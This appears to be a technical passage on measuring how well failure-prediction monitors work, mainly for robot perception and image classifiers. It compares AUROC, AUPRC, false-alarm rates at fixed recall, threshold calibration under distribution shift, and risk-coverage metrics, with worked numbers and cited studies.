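Suppose a monitor has miss rate m at false-alarm rate f. Every missed failure scores below the threshold, and every sound case that raises a false alarm scores at or above it, so each such pair is in the wrong order. These pairs make up a share m·f of all pairs. The total share of wrongly ordered pairs is 1 − AUROC, which gives

m·f ≤ 1 − AUROC.

If a predictor has an AUROC of 0.99, its false-alarm rate multiplied by its miss rate can be at most 0.01 at any threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it could therefore still miss every failure. This would happen if 1% of sound cases scored higher than any failure and all other sound cases scored lower than every failure. The high-scoring sound cases might be views into a low sun, which look alarming but which the detector handles correctly.

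An engineer who noticed this pattern could repair it, because the highest scores would contain no failures. Without such reversals, a higher score always goes with an equal or higher probability of failure, and the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) reports that curves measured from data usually aren't concave. It describes a remedy that merges neighbouring ranges of scores wherever the failure rate falls as the score rises, which replaces each dent in the curve with a straight line. The repaired curve applies to new data only if the merged ranges keep their failure rates there.

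Concavity halves the permitted product. At the operating point (f, 1 − m), draw a straight line that touches the curve from above, with slope s. The whole curve lies on or below this line, so it cannot enter the triangle between the line, the left edge of the plot and the top. The triangle has height m + s·f and width f + m/s, and its area is

½(m + s·f)(f + m/s) = m·f + ½(m²/s + s·f²).

The area is smallest when s = m/f, where it equals 2·m·f. Since the area above the curve is 1 − AUROC,

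m·f ≤ (1 − AUROC) / 2.

The smallest triangle starts at recall 1 − 2m and ends at false-alarm rate 2f, so the bound applies when m and f are each at most one half. Predictor B meets the bound exactly, because it misses half the failures at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is half of 1 − 0.90.

If the ROC curve is concave, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 can still miss half of all failures at a false-alarm rate of 1%. To guarantee that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate can both be kept to at most 1%, AUROC must be at least 0.9998 for a concave curve and 0.9999 for a curve of any shape. The robot that can tolerate a miss rate of only 10⁻⁴ would need an AUROC of 0.999998 with a concave curve, even if it could tolerate a false-alarm rate of 1%.

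### When a low AUROC rules a predictor out

A concave curve lies on or above the straight lines from (0, 0) to any of its points and from there to (1, 1). If a monitor reaches recall t at false-alarm rate f, the area under those two lines is ½·t·f + ½(1 − f)(1 + t), so

AUROC ≥ (1 + t − f) / 2.

A predictor with a concave ROC curve therefore needs an AUROC of at least 0.99 to reach 99% recall at 1% false alarms. If its AUROC is lower, it can be ruled out without checking its thresholds. If the curve isn't concave, the condition is only AUROC ≥ t·(1 − f), or about 0.98 in this case.

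*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) works through the limits on AUROC for a predictor with 80% recall at a 25% false alarm rate. If the curve may take any non-decreasing shape, AUROC can be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95. If the curve must also be concave, the range narrows to between 0.775 and 0.90, so predictors with quite different AUROCs can still share this operating point.

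The bounds turn a required operating point into two limits on AUROC. For concave curves they are:

| Miss rate at most | False-alarm rate at most | Impossible below | Guaranteed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.9998 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.99495 | 0.999998 |

An AUROC between the two limits doesn't show whether a predictor is adequate for the task. Most published values for robot perception are in this range or below it, so AUROC can rule out a predictor but in practice cannot qualify one for a demanding task.

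Yatbaz and colleagues' best predictor, which uses four frames and features from two layers, has an AUROC of 0.704. If the ROC curve is concave, recall can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 40.8 percentage points, so 95% recall would require false alarms on at least 54% of sound frames. The measured rate was 76%. At 99% recall, every version they tested raised alarms on 92% to 95% of sound frames.

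Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained a missed road user. At 95% recall, the best predictor would catch about 872 of these failures and raise about 3,870 false alarms, a precision of 18%, compared with 15% for random alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues present the predictor as a lightweight supervisory signal and don't claim that it can ensure safety by itself.

If the curve is concave, the monitor for Rahman and colleagues' detector trained on BDD and tested on KITTI must have warned on at least 64% of the good frames. The earlier estimate, which did not assume concavity, was at least 28%.

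### The argument for comparing without a threshold

The case for AUROC is that the right threshold depends on the robot, and researchers who propose a new predictor may not know which robot will use it. Comparing methods at a single threshold would favour whichever method happened to suit it, and another team can choose its own threshold later. McDermott and colleagues argue that when the threshold is unknown, there is no reason to value correcting one ranking mistake over another. AUROC gives equal credit for correcting each.

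Differences in score scales also make it hard to set a common threshold. *VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) uses the regions of space that a robot arm's gripper passes through to predict whether the arm will fail. It compares 34 formulas for scoring these regions, on four control models and with three region sizes. The paper calls a universal threshold for all these combinations "arbitrary and potentially unfair", since the same value could be strict for one formula and lax for another. Its best formulas had an average AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.655 for the best existing method tested.

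Choosing a threshold after seeing the results can also make a method look better than it is. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026), which predicts failures in long robot tasks, tries several settings and reports the one with the best balanced accuracy in cross-validation. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. The paper also reports AUROC so that its conclusions don't depend only on that choice.

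Results in *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) show how comparing predictors at different thresholds can mislead. The paper's predictor tries to flag frames in which an object detector has missed an object. With one detector on KITTI, it missed 21% of these frames, while a simpler predictor missed 6%. The simpler one may have missed fewer only because its threshold was lower. The reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, imply precisions of about 98% for the new predictor and 96% for the simpler one, assuming that F1 refers to frames with missed objects. For every 100 such frames, the new predictor would have raised about 1.3 false alarms and the simpler one about 3.6.

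The new predictor also has the higher AUROC, 0.912 compared with 0.891. This shows only that it separates the frames better on average, not "across all operating points", as Keser and Knoll conclude. They don't report false-alarm rates, so the other predictor may still be better at high recall.

Critics object that AUROC's average includes thresholds nobody would use. Four fifths of the ROC plot covers false-alarm rates above 20%, at which few robots could do useful work. *PSA*, a post about detectors for misaligned AI systems, borrows an example from research on privacy attacks. An attack that confidently reveals a secret about one person in 1,000 and does no better than chance on everyone else can have the same AUROC as an attack that does very slightly better than chance on everyone, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

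The post recommends reporting recall at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and drawing the ROC curve with logarithmic axes. For a robot that must catch nearly every failure, it would be more useful to plot the miss rate on a logarithmic axis than recall. An increase in recall from 99% to 99.99% is barely visible on a recall axis, even though it reduces the miss rate from 1% to 0.01%.

Good predictors can also differ more than their AUROCs suggest. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) compares two monitors for a network that controls a robot arm. One uses the network's raw internal activity, and the other first breaks that activity into features that people can name. Their AUROCs were 0.988 and 0.991, but the second monitor raised half as many false alarms. A high AUROC may not reflect skill at predicting failures,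 since episode length alone can yield an AUROC of 1.000. Small robot trials also leave wide confidence intervals around the AUROC.

Some researchers limit the area to useful thresholds. The 2022 survey *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI* describes a two-way partial AUC that counts only the area above a minimum recall and to the left of a maximum false-alarm rate. If the minimum recall were 95% and the maximum false-alarm rate 30%, predictor A would score zero, because it reaches 95% recall only at a false-alarm rate of 68%. Predictor B would cover about a third of the available area. But choosing the limits requires some of the knowledge about the robot that AUROC was supposed to make unnecessary.

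The lack of an agreed threshold is a good reason not to publish results at only one threshold. A paper can still publish the whole ROC curve along with the area under it, because neither depends on choosing a threshold. Yatbaz and colleagues give both the AUROC and the false-alarm rate at nine levels of recall, so readers can find the part of the curve relevant to a particular robot.

### The area under the precision-recall curve

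The usual alternative to AUROC is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall over all thresholds. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), on failure detection for robot arms, uses AUPRC because it "eliminates threshold selection as a confounding variable", an advantage others also claim for AUROC. AUPRC can be read as the monitor's precision averaged over failures, where the precision for each failure is measured at the highest threshold that still catches it.

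Because precision depends on prevalence, so does AUPRC. For predictors A and B, whose AUROC is 0.90 throughout, it changes as follows:

| Prevalence | Predictor A | Predictor B | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 2% | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.2% | 0.029 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

AUPRC makes false alarms easier to see when failures are rare. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating medical image analysis, simulates a rare condition for which a classifier has an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision, a common estimate of AUPRC, of only 0.32. Because AUPRC depends on prevalence, values from different test sets are hard to compare. An AUPRC of 0.23 is about eleven times the random level at 2% prevalence but hardly better than random at 20%.

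AUPRC is also higher for A than for B at every prevalence in the table, although only B can catch 99% of failures without raising alarms almost everywhere. McDermott and colleagues explain why. Both areas penalise false alarms, but AUPRC gives more weight to those at high thresholds, where the monitor raises few alarms in total, so correcting a ranking mistake near the top of the list improves AUPRC more than correcting one near the bottom. The failures that a monitor is likely to miss are near the bottom. McDermott and colleagues conclude that when misses are much worse than false alarms, a metric should favour corrections among low scores, however rare the failures are. AUPRC instead favours corrections among high scores, and AUROC weights all corrections equally.

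They also reject the common claim that AUPRC is generally better for rare events. In one of their simulations, positive cases made up 5% of one group and 1% of another. They repeatedly made small random changes to the ranking and kept the version that scored best on one of the metrics. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, whereas selecting by AUPRC improved it in the group with more positives and made it worse in the other. A team that selects a failure predictor by AUPRC could similarly improve its warnings in darkness, where perception often fails, but make them worse in daylight, where failures are rare.

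AUPRC is also hard to measure when failures are few. *Resolving power* (2023), which compares how well metrics distinguish between classifiers, notes that the measured precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate of the true one in small samples with strong class imbalance.

The preference for few false alarms appears in the results of *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026), which predicts failures from the positions of objects around a robot arm. On a waste-sorting task, Rolland and colleagues compared a version that models the relations between objects with a simpler one that follows only each object's path. The simpler version had the higher AUPRC, 0.55 versus 0.50. As an alarm, it caught 59% of the failed time steps with a false-alarm rate of 7%, while the other version caught 82% with a false-alarm rate of 20%. They also found that the ranking of the existing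 methods they tested changed once a calibrated threshold turned the scores into alarms.

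## False-positive rate at fixed recall, and whether the threshold holds in new conditions

A robot uses one threshold at a time, so many papers report a single point on the ROC curve alongside the area under it. This is usually the false-positive rate at 95% recall, written FPR95 or FPR@95TPR. With failure as the positive class, an evaluator lowers the threshold until the predictor flags 95% of the failures in the test set, then measures the share of non-failures it also flags.

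At 95% recall, predictor A has a false-positive rate of 68% and predictor B has one of 19%, as in the earlier comparison. Reaching that recall with 200 failures means catching 190, so A must catch 20 of the 30 failures in its unsuspicious group.

### Fixing the false-alarm rate instead

Evaluators can instead fix the false-alarm rate and report the miss rate. At 5% false alarms, A misses 15% of failures and B misses 75%. This measure suits a robot that can tolerate only a limited number of unnecessary stops. Engineers can also set the threshold from non-failure cases alone, which are usually plentiful.

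*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) sets thresholds by false-positive rate for software agents doing airline and retail tasks. A threshold that flagged 10% of good runs caught 63.2% of failed ones, and one that flagged 5% caught 57.6%. Precision was about 97% to 99%, but 87% of the test runs were failures. If only 1% of runs failed, precision at the same detection and false-positive rates would be 6% for the looser threshold and 10% for the stricter one. The paper recommends choosing the threshold by the number of alerts an operations team can handle. For a robot, this would control the false alarms but not the miss rate.

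*Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2024) defines two measures for a monitor that discards individual boxes from a detector's output. The first is the share of false boxes removed when the monitor keeps a fixed share of correct ones. The second is the share of correct boxes kept when the monitor removes a fixed share of false ones. When the monitor kept 95% of correct boxes, it removed 72% of the false ones on KITTI and 38% on BDD. Keeping 98% instead of 95% roughly halved the share of false boxes removed.

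False alarms from this kind of monitor can be dangerous, because discarding a correct box removes a real object from the car's view. On KITTI, the detector produced about two false boxes for every 100 correct ones. At that ratio, a threshold that keeps 95% of correct boxes discards five correct boxes for every 1.4 false ones it removes.

### One label, two winners

When sound episodes are the positive class, "FPR at 95% TPR" becomes the miss rate at 5% false alarms, and the better predictor changes:

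| Positive class | What "FPR at 95% TPR" measures | Predictor A | Predictor B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | False-alarm rate at 95% recall | 68% | 19% | B |
| Sound episodes | Miss rate at 5% false alarms | 15% | 75% | A |

The two rows use the same predictors and the same test. AUROC would not show the difference, because it is 0.90 for both predictors under both conventions.

Published work uses both conventions and a few others. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of choosing thresholds for classifier monitors. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) predicts when an object detector will miss a person. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) trains classifiers to be less overconfident, and *Conformal Thinking* (2026) limits errors in reasoning on a compute budget.

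| Paper | Positive class | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues | Frames with a missed road user | False-alarm rate at fixed recall |
| Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues | False boxes | Both measures |
| *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* | Failed runs | Recall at fixed false-alarm rates |
| Dang and colleagues | Wrong predictions | "FNR@95TNR", the miss rate at 5% false alarms |
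| *OpenMix* | Correct predictions | "FPR95", the miss rate at 5% false alarms |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Images with a missed person | People found at a threshold set for 5% false alarms |
| *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* | Not stated | "FPR95" |
| *Conformal Thinking* | Correct answers | "FPR", the share of wrong answers among those given |

*OpenMix* and Dang and colleagues report the same quantity under opposite names. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* compares its method with *OpenMix* on the same metric, so it probably also treats correct predictions as positive. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, its method had an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.862 for the classifier's own confidence, but its FPR95 was slightly worse, at 64.9% compared with 64.0%. If it does use the same convention as *OpenMix*, the new method separates errors from correct predictions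 better overall but misses slightly more errors when 5% of correct predictions are flagged.

### Averaging over part of the curve

The partial area under the ROC curve summarizes performance over a range of thresholds instead of at a single one. Dividing the area between two false-alarm rates by the width of that range gives the average recall within it. For false-alarm rates from 0 to 5%, the average recall is 43% for A and 13% for B. From 0 to 20%, it is 75% for A and 50% for B.

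A has the higher partial AUC over every range of false-alarm rates that starts at zero and ends below 100%. It builds up a lead before the curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 17%, and B fully closes the gap only at 100%. An engineer who suspects that B is better at high recall therefore has to restrict the range of recall instead. Between 95% and 100% recall, the false-alarm rate averages 84% for A and 19.5% for B. The two-way partial AUC described earlier restricts both ranges at once.

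A partial area under the curve is less sensitive to individual cases than a single point on the curve, but it still depends on the chosen range. The "partial AUC" values in two papers may cover opposite ends of the curve.

### The failures below the threshold

A robot that can tolerate a miss rate of only 10⁻⁴ needs a recall of 99.99%. A threshold that catches 95% of failures misses 500 times as many as the robot can tolerate, so the false-positive rate at that threshold (FPR95) is of little use. FPR95 also doesn't measure how far below the threshold the remaining failures lie. Suppose 4% of a detector's failures involve people in wheelchairs, and the predictor gives every one of those failures its lowest possible score. The predictor's FPR95 could still be 1%, because the other failures are enough to reach 95% recall.

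A concave ROC curve doesn't solve this. If a predictor has a false-alarm rate of 1% at 95% recall, the curve must stay on or above the straight line from that point to (1, 1). That line reaches 99.99% recall at a false-alarm rate of

0.01 + 0.99 × (0.9999 − 0.95) / 0.05 ≈ 99.8%.

A predictor with an excellent false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) may have to raise an alarm on almost every case without a failure to reach the 99.99% recall the robot requires. The false-positive rate at 99.99% recall would be more relevant, but few tests contain enough failures to measure it.

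Even the 95% level is uncertain in a test with 200 failures, since the ten lowest-scoring failures determine where the threshold goes. Of A's 200 failures, 30 fell in the unsuspicious group. Chance could easily have put 22 there instead, which would have lowered FPR95 from 68% to 57%. The threshold's recall also varies. If an engineer repeated the test many times, each with 200 new, independent failures, about 95% of the thresholds would miss between 3% and 9% of future failures.

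If the engineer set the threshold at the lowest score among the 200 failures, the monitor would catch all of them but would still miss, on average, one in 201 future failures. That is about 0.5%, or 50 times the permitted rate. The engineer would need 10,000 test failures for a threshold that misses just one of them to have a measured miss rate of 10⁻⁴.

### Choosing the threshold before the test

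To compute FPR95, an evaluator uses the test labels to find the threshold that gives 95% recall. A deployed robot has no such labels, so its engineer fixes the threshold beforehand. The recall and false-positive rate then depend on the scores the failure predictor produces in deployment.

Suppose that the scores of sound cases follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores of failures follow the same curve with a mean of 3. The engineer sets the threshold at 1.64 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Then the robot moves somewhere new, and every score goes up or down by one:

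| Change in all scores | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall | False-alarm rate at the fixed threshold | Miss rate at the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 8.8% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Up by 1 | 0.983 | 8.8% | 26% | 0.9% |
| Down by 1 | 0.983 | 8.8% | 0.4% | 36% |

The scores shift but keep their order, so AUROC stays the same. The false-alarm rate at 95% recall also stays the same, because the evaluator adjusts the threshold to match the shifted scores. The robot's threshold stays fixed, so the robot repeatedly stops when nothing is wrong in one environment and misses more than a third of failures in the other.

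*SECURE-AI* (2026) gives an extreme example, from audio, of a threshold that did not hold on new data. Its monitor separates real coughs from sounds that a detector has mistaken for coughs by measuring how far each sound lies from a reference set of real coughs. At the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data, the monitor rejected 29% of real coughs in the validation data and 79% in the test data. The rate rose because of a flaw in the set-up: the reference set came from the validation coughs themselves. Their average distance from it was therefore 30.8, compared with 44.7 for the test coughs, and the threshold of 39.5 lay between the two.

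The monitor's AUROC on the test data was 0.86, which *SECURE-AI* fairly calls the "honest summary" of the signal. But someone using that threshold would lose four out of five real coughs, and the paper says that a deployed system needs a threshold calibrated on data from its own surroundings.

Testing a threshold on the same data used to set it can also hide its failure to hold in new conditions. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores in an undisturbed robot run, so 5% of the steps in that run lie above it. The paper also evaluates warnings on that run, but describes the result as a calibration check, not an estimate of the false-alarm rate on new data.

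A separate calibration set has to be large enough to set a reliable threshold. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) monitors streams of inputs and sets each threshold at the 97th percentile of the highest scores from 50 normal streams, so only two or three streams determine it. This should produce false alarms on about 3% of streams, but the rate ranged from 2% to 10% across classifiers. The paper did not test whether noise in the thresholds explains this spread.

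Small tests can make it hard to tell a real change from chance. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) reports that a fault detector for a space launcher had a false-alarm rate of 3% on one test set and 6% on another, and missed about 30% of faulty trajectories on both. The 3% is based on only two false alarms, so the difference may not be real. Raising one of the detector's thresholds from 0.75 to 0.92 would have cut false alarms from 21 to 1 across the two sets, but testing whether the improvement holds would require new data.

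The gap can be just as wide on a physical system: on one robot, a threshold set for 5% false alarms produced 26.5%.

### Tuning for a threat that nobody foresaw

In 2024, Dang and colleagues tested how much setting a threshold depends on knowing in advance what will go wrong. They built 24 monitors by combining three datasets of small images, two network architectures and four scoring methods published between 2016 and 2020. They tested each monitor on nine threats, one at a time. Three were sets of images showing things outside the classifier's categories, three were distortions (changed brightness, pixelation and blur), and three were adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make the classifier fail.

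Dang and colleagues built the set for tuning the threshold in four ways:

- ordinary images only;
- ordinary images and examples of the coming threat;
- ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats;
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats.

Dang and colleagues ran 24 × 9 × 4 = 864 experiments. At first, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the tuning set. In 116 experiments, the resulting monitor rejected every image in the evaluation set. They attribute this to the imbalance between correct and wrong predictions in many tuning sets.

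F1 can favour such a threshold. If 80% of a tuning set are failures, a monitor that always raises an alarm has 80% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.89. A monitor that catches 80% of the failures with a 10% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 0.88. Tuning for F1 would therefore select the first monitor, even though it would never let the robot move.

Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they repeated examples from the smaller class until the classes were roughly balanced, then tuned for F1. In the other, they tuned for the geometric mean of recall and the share of correct predictions accepted, a mean that is zero if the monitor rejects everything. Tuning for balanced F1 led to fewer missed errors, while tuning for the geometric mean led to fewer false alarms.

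The study's main finding was that monitors did worse when the threat they would later face was missing from the tuning set. Tuning on ordinary images together with that threat gave the best thresholds. Adding it to a set that already contained the other eight threats made no measurable difference, probably because the other examples diluted its influence.

Dang and colleagues also tested whether examples of unrelated threats help when the future threat is unknown. The examples improved thresholds tuned for balanced F1 but worsened those tuned for the geometric mean. When they compared the better version of each approach, ordinary images alone, tuned for the geometric mean, did better on the geometric mean and about equally well on F1, so they recommend leaving out the unrelated threats. In the example they examined, a mixture of threats spread the scores so widely that tuning for balanced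 F1 set the threshold too low and tuning for the geometric mean set it too high.

The common rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions in the tuning set also scored lower on F1 and the geometric mean than tuning for the geometric mean. This result matters less for a robot with a fixed limit on false alarms, because the geometric mean weights recall and false alarms equally, even when a missed failure does more harm than a false alarm or the reverse.

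The statistical tests compare ranks, so they show which tuning set tended to perform best but not how many more failures the others missed. The monitors and images are also very different from those of a robot on the road. The study may be most useful for its criticism of how researchers test monitors. Many split a benchmark into one part for tuning and another for evaluation. Dang and colleagues point out that this amounts to knowing the threat in advance, so the results may be better than a robot would achieve against a new threat.

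### Missed people in cartoons and bad weather

Zimmermann and colleagues predict failures of an object detector, YOLOv8, by comparing its internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. A large angle between the two sets of features signals a likely failure, meaning an image in which YOLOv8 misses at least one person. The researchers set the threshold for 5% false alarms on COCO, a standard collection of ordinary photographs. They then applied it unchanged to COCO-O, which contains cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and scenes in rain, snow or fog.

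Zimmermann and colleagues equate a false-positive rate of 0% with accepting every image, so failures must be the positive class and a false positive must be a needless rejection. Their main measure, person recall, is the share of people that YOLOv8 finds in the images the monitor accepts, not the share of failures that the monitor catches. If every accepted image contained ten people and YOLOv8 missed one in each, person recall would be 90% even though every accepted image was a failure.

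| | COCO | COCO-O average |
|---|---|---|
| People found in all images | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| People found in accepted images | 84.5% | 34.2% |
| Gain from the monitor, in percentage points | 20.2 | 5.1 |
| Monitor's AUROC | 0.929 | 0.803 |

The share of people found in accepted images is 50 percentage points lower on COCO-O than on COCO. About 35 of these points come from the detector itself, which finds far fewer people in drawings and tattoos. The other 15 come from the monitor's smaller gain. On COCO, the monitor reduces the share of people missed from 35.7% to 15.5%, a cut of 57%. On COCO-O, it reduces the share from 70.9% to 65.8%, a cut of only 7%. In bad weather, the condition most relevant to a vehicle, the cut is 16%.

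The lower AUROC shows that the monitor ranks the unusual images less well, and the threshold may also be too lenient for them. The share of people found in accepted COCO-O images is 55.8% when averaged over all false-alarm rates, but 34.2% at the fixed threshold. On COCO, the average is 90.4% and the share at the fixed threshold is 84.5%. A stricter threshold would therefore probably have helped more on COCO-O than on COCO, though it would also have rejected more images. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the fixed threshold raised on COCO-O, so it is unclear how far the false-alarm rate was from 5%.

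The paper concludes that person recall is 85% on both ordinary photographs and new kinds of image, but its results support this only for ordinary photographs. Even among those, YOLOv8 missed more than one in seven people in the images the monitor accepted.

### A risk limit tested only on ordinary images

An engineer can also choose a threshold to limit the error rate among accepted predictions. Gogulapati does this in *ShiftGuard* but does not test the threshold under changed conditions. The code includes an image-corruption module that the experiment did not use, and Gogulapati leaves testing fixed thresholds on corrupted images to future work. The statistical guarantee behind the limit assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images. *Conformal Thinking*, which also limits an error rate, states that distribution shift "tends to break all guarantees".

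On ordinary images, with 1,000 calibration images and a 5% limit on accepted errors, a monitor using the entropy score accepted 8,482 of 10,000 test images. The classifier was wrong on 174 of those (2.05%). It made 708 errors in total, so the monitor missed 25% of them, and it raised false alarms on 11% of correct predictions. With a 10% limit, the monitor missed 59% of errors. Accepting every image would also have met the 10% limit, because the classifier's overall error rate was only 7.1%.

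The 5% limit could fail in new conditions even if the monitor kept working just as well. Suppose it still missed 25% of errors and raised false alarms on 11% of correct predictions, but poor light made the classifier wrong more often. Once the classifier's error rate rose above about 16%, more than 5% of the accepted predictions would be wrong.

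## Risk-coverage curves and the areas under them

Coverage is the share of predictions for which a monitor raises no alarm, and selective risk is the error rate among these accepted predictions. A stricter alarm threshold lowers coverage and, if the monitor's scores are informative, also lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage over all thresholds.

### Building the curve

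The eight cases used earlier to build an ROC curve also give a risk-coverage curve. The monitor accepts the most confident case first, which is the one with the lowest failure score, and then works towards the least confident:

| Cases accepted | Latest case | Accepted failures | Selective risk | Accepted failures as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sound | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | sound | 0 | 0% | 0% |
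| 3 | failure | 1 | 33% | 12.5% |
| 4 | sound | 1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 5 | sound | 1 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 6 | failure | 2 | 33% | 25% |
| 7 | sound | 2 | 29% | 25% |
| 8 | failure | 3 | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Selective risk jumps when the monitor accepts a failure, then falls as it accepts more sound cases. The last column never falls, because its denominator is always all eight cases.

AURC is the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, so it equals the average selective risk over all coverages, and lower values are better. For the eight cases it is about 0.22. Random scores would give 0.375 on average, which is the overall error rate.

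Even a perfect predictor has an AURC above zero, because at full coverage the monitor accepts every error. If a share r of predictions is wrong and all of them come last, selective risk stays at zero up to coverage 1 − r and then rises to r. The area is

r + (1 − r)·ln(1 − r).

Excess AURC is the AURC minus this minimum, which is about 0.0002 at an error rate of 2%.

For predictors A and B, with 10,000 episodes and 200 failures, the curve looks like this:

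| Coverage | A: selective risk | A: failures missed | B: selective risk | B: failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.32% | 16 | 0% | 0 |
| 78.4% | 0.32% | 25 | 0% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.32% | 29 | 1.19% | 107 |
| 93.4% | 0.32% | 30 | 1.49% | 139 |
| 100% | 2% | 200 | 2% | 200 |

At the corner points compared earlier, A accepts 93.4% of episodes with 0.32% errors, and B accepts 78.4% with none. The two curves cross at a coverage of about 81%. AURC is about 0.0038 for A and 0.0023 for B. Lower is better, so AURC ranks B higher even though their AUROCs are equal. Subtracting the minimum possible AURC leaves 0.0036 for A and 0.0021 for B.

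### One score for the classifier and its predictor

AUROC and the risk-coverage curve also respond differently to changes in the perception system. Suppose that after retraining, 200 randomly chosen episodes that used to be sound now fail. If the predictor gives these new failures its highest scores, AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.95, because half of all failures are now trivially easy to detect. AURC gets worse, as it should, since the robot misses as many failures as before and has 200 more that force it into the fallback.

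*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) centres its case for AURC on this point. Many methods for estimating confidence change how the classifier trains, so each is in effect tested on a different set of failures. Reporting accuracy beside AUROC would reveal the change but leave someone to decide how to weigh the two, whereas AURC combines them in one number.

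Their example is ConfidNet, an extra network that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the true class. It had a better AUROC than the baseline, Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the baseline had the better AURC. The scores were 0.0670 for the baseline and 0.0727 for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 0.00523 and 0.00532 on CIFAR-10, a gap of under 2%.

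Jaeger and colleagues then built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, to compare methods from research fields that had rarely tested their work against each other's. It has six image datasets, including tissue samples, wildlife photographs and house numbers. The test images include ordinary ones, ones with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and classes absent from training. No method from the literature beat the simplest baseline, the classifier's highest class probability, across the whole range. That baseline, with or without dropout, was best or close to best everywhere except on new classes. All the tests used still images, so they don't show whether the result holds for a robot's camera stream.

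Rounding error may partly explain the baseline's weak results in earlier studies. When the probabilities of very confident predictions round to exactly 1, those predictions can no longer be ranked against each other. For one large network on CIFAR-10, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers alone cut AURC from 0.0035 to 0.00095.

Risk-coverage curves also work when errors vary in size, as in distance estimates. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) uses them for networks that outline organs and tumours, where an outline can be slightly or badly wrong. In its example, four outlines have errors of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72 and are in the correct order of confidence. Swapping the first two or the last two lowers a rank correlation by the same amount, but AURC rises from 0.335 to 0.435 after the first swap and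 only to 0.336 after the second. AURC is therefore closer to what matters to a user, though an average can still hide a rare large error that the controller can't tolerate.

### How much a confident error counts

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) rejects AURC, although three of the four people who had made the case for it two years earlier helped write the paper. It accepts selective risk as a description of one threshold, such as the probability that a patient's accepted diagnosis is wrong. It objects to averaging selective risk over all thresholds. If the single most confident prediction is wrong, selective risk starts at 100%, then falls to 50% and 33% as the monitor accepts two correct predictions, and the area includes all of these values.

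*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact size of this effect. Let t be the share of predictions that are at least as confident as a given error. AURC is the error rate with each error weighted by −ln t. Traub and colleagues' replacement, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), uses the last column of the eight-case table in place of selective risk. It weights each error by 1 − t, the share of coverages at which the monitor accepts that error.

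| Position of the error, from most confident | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

These weights explain why B has a better AURC than A. A's 30 hard failures are spread throughout its unsuspicious group, including its most confident episodes, and account for 85% of its AURC. B's first failure doesn't appear until coverage reaches 78.4%.

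The weights also make AURC sensitive to mistakes in the test labels. Mislabeling B's most confident episode as a failure would raise B's AURC by about 42% but its AUGRC by less than 5%. Traub and colleagues found a similar case when comparing two methods on CIFAR-10. One had the more accurate classifier and the higher AUROC but the worse AURC, because of a few confident errors among 446. The images behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabeled.

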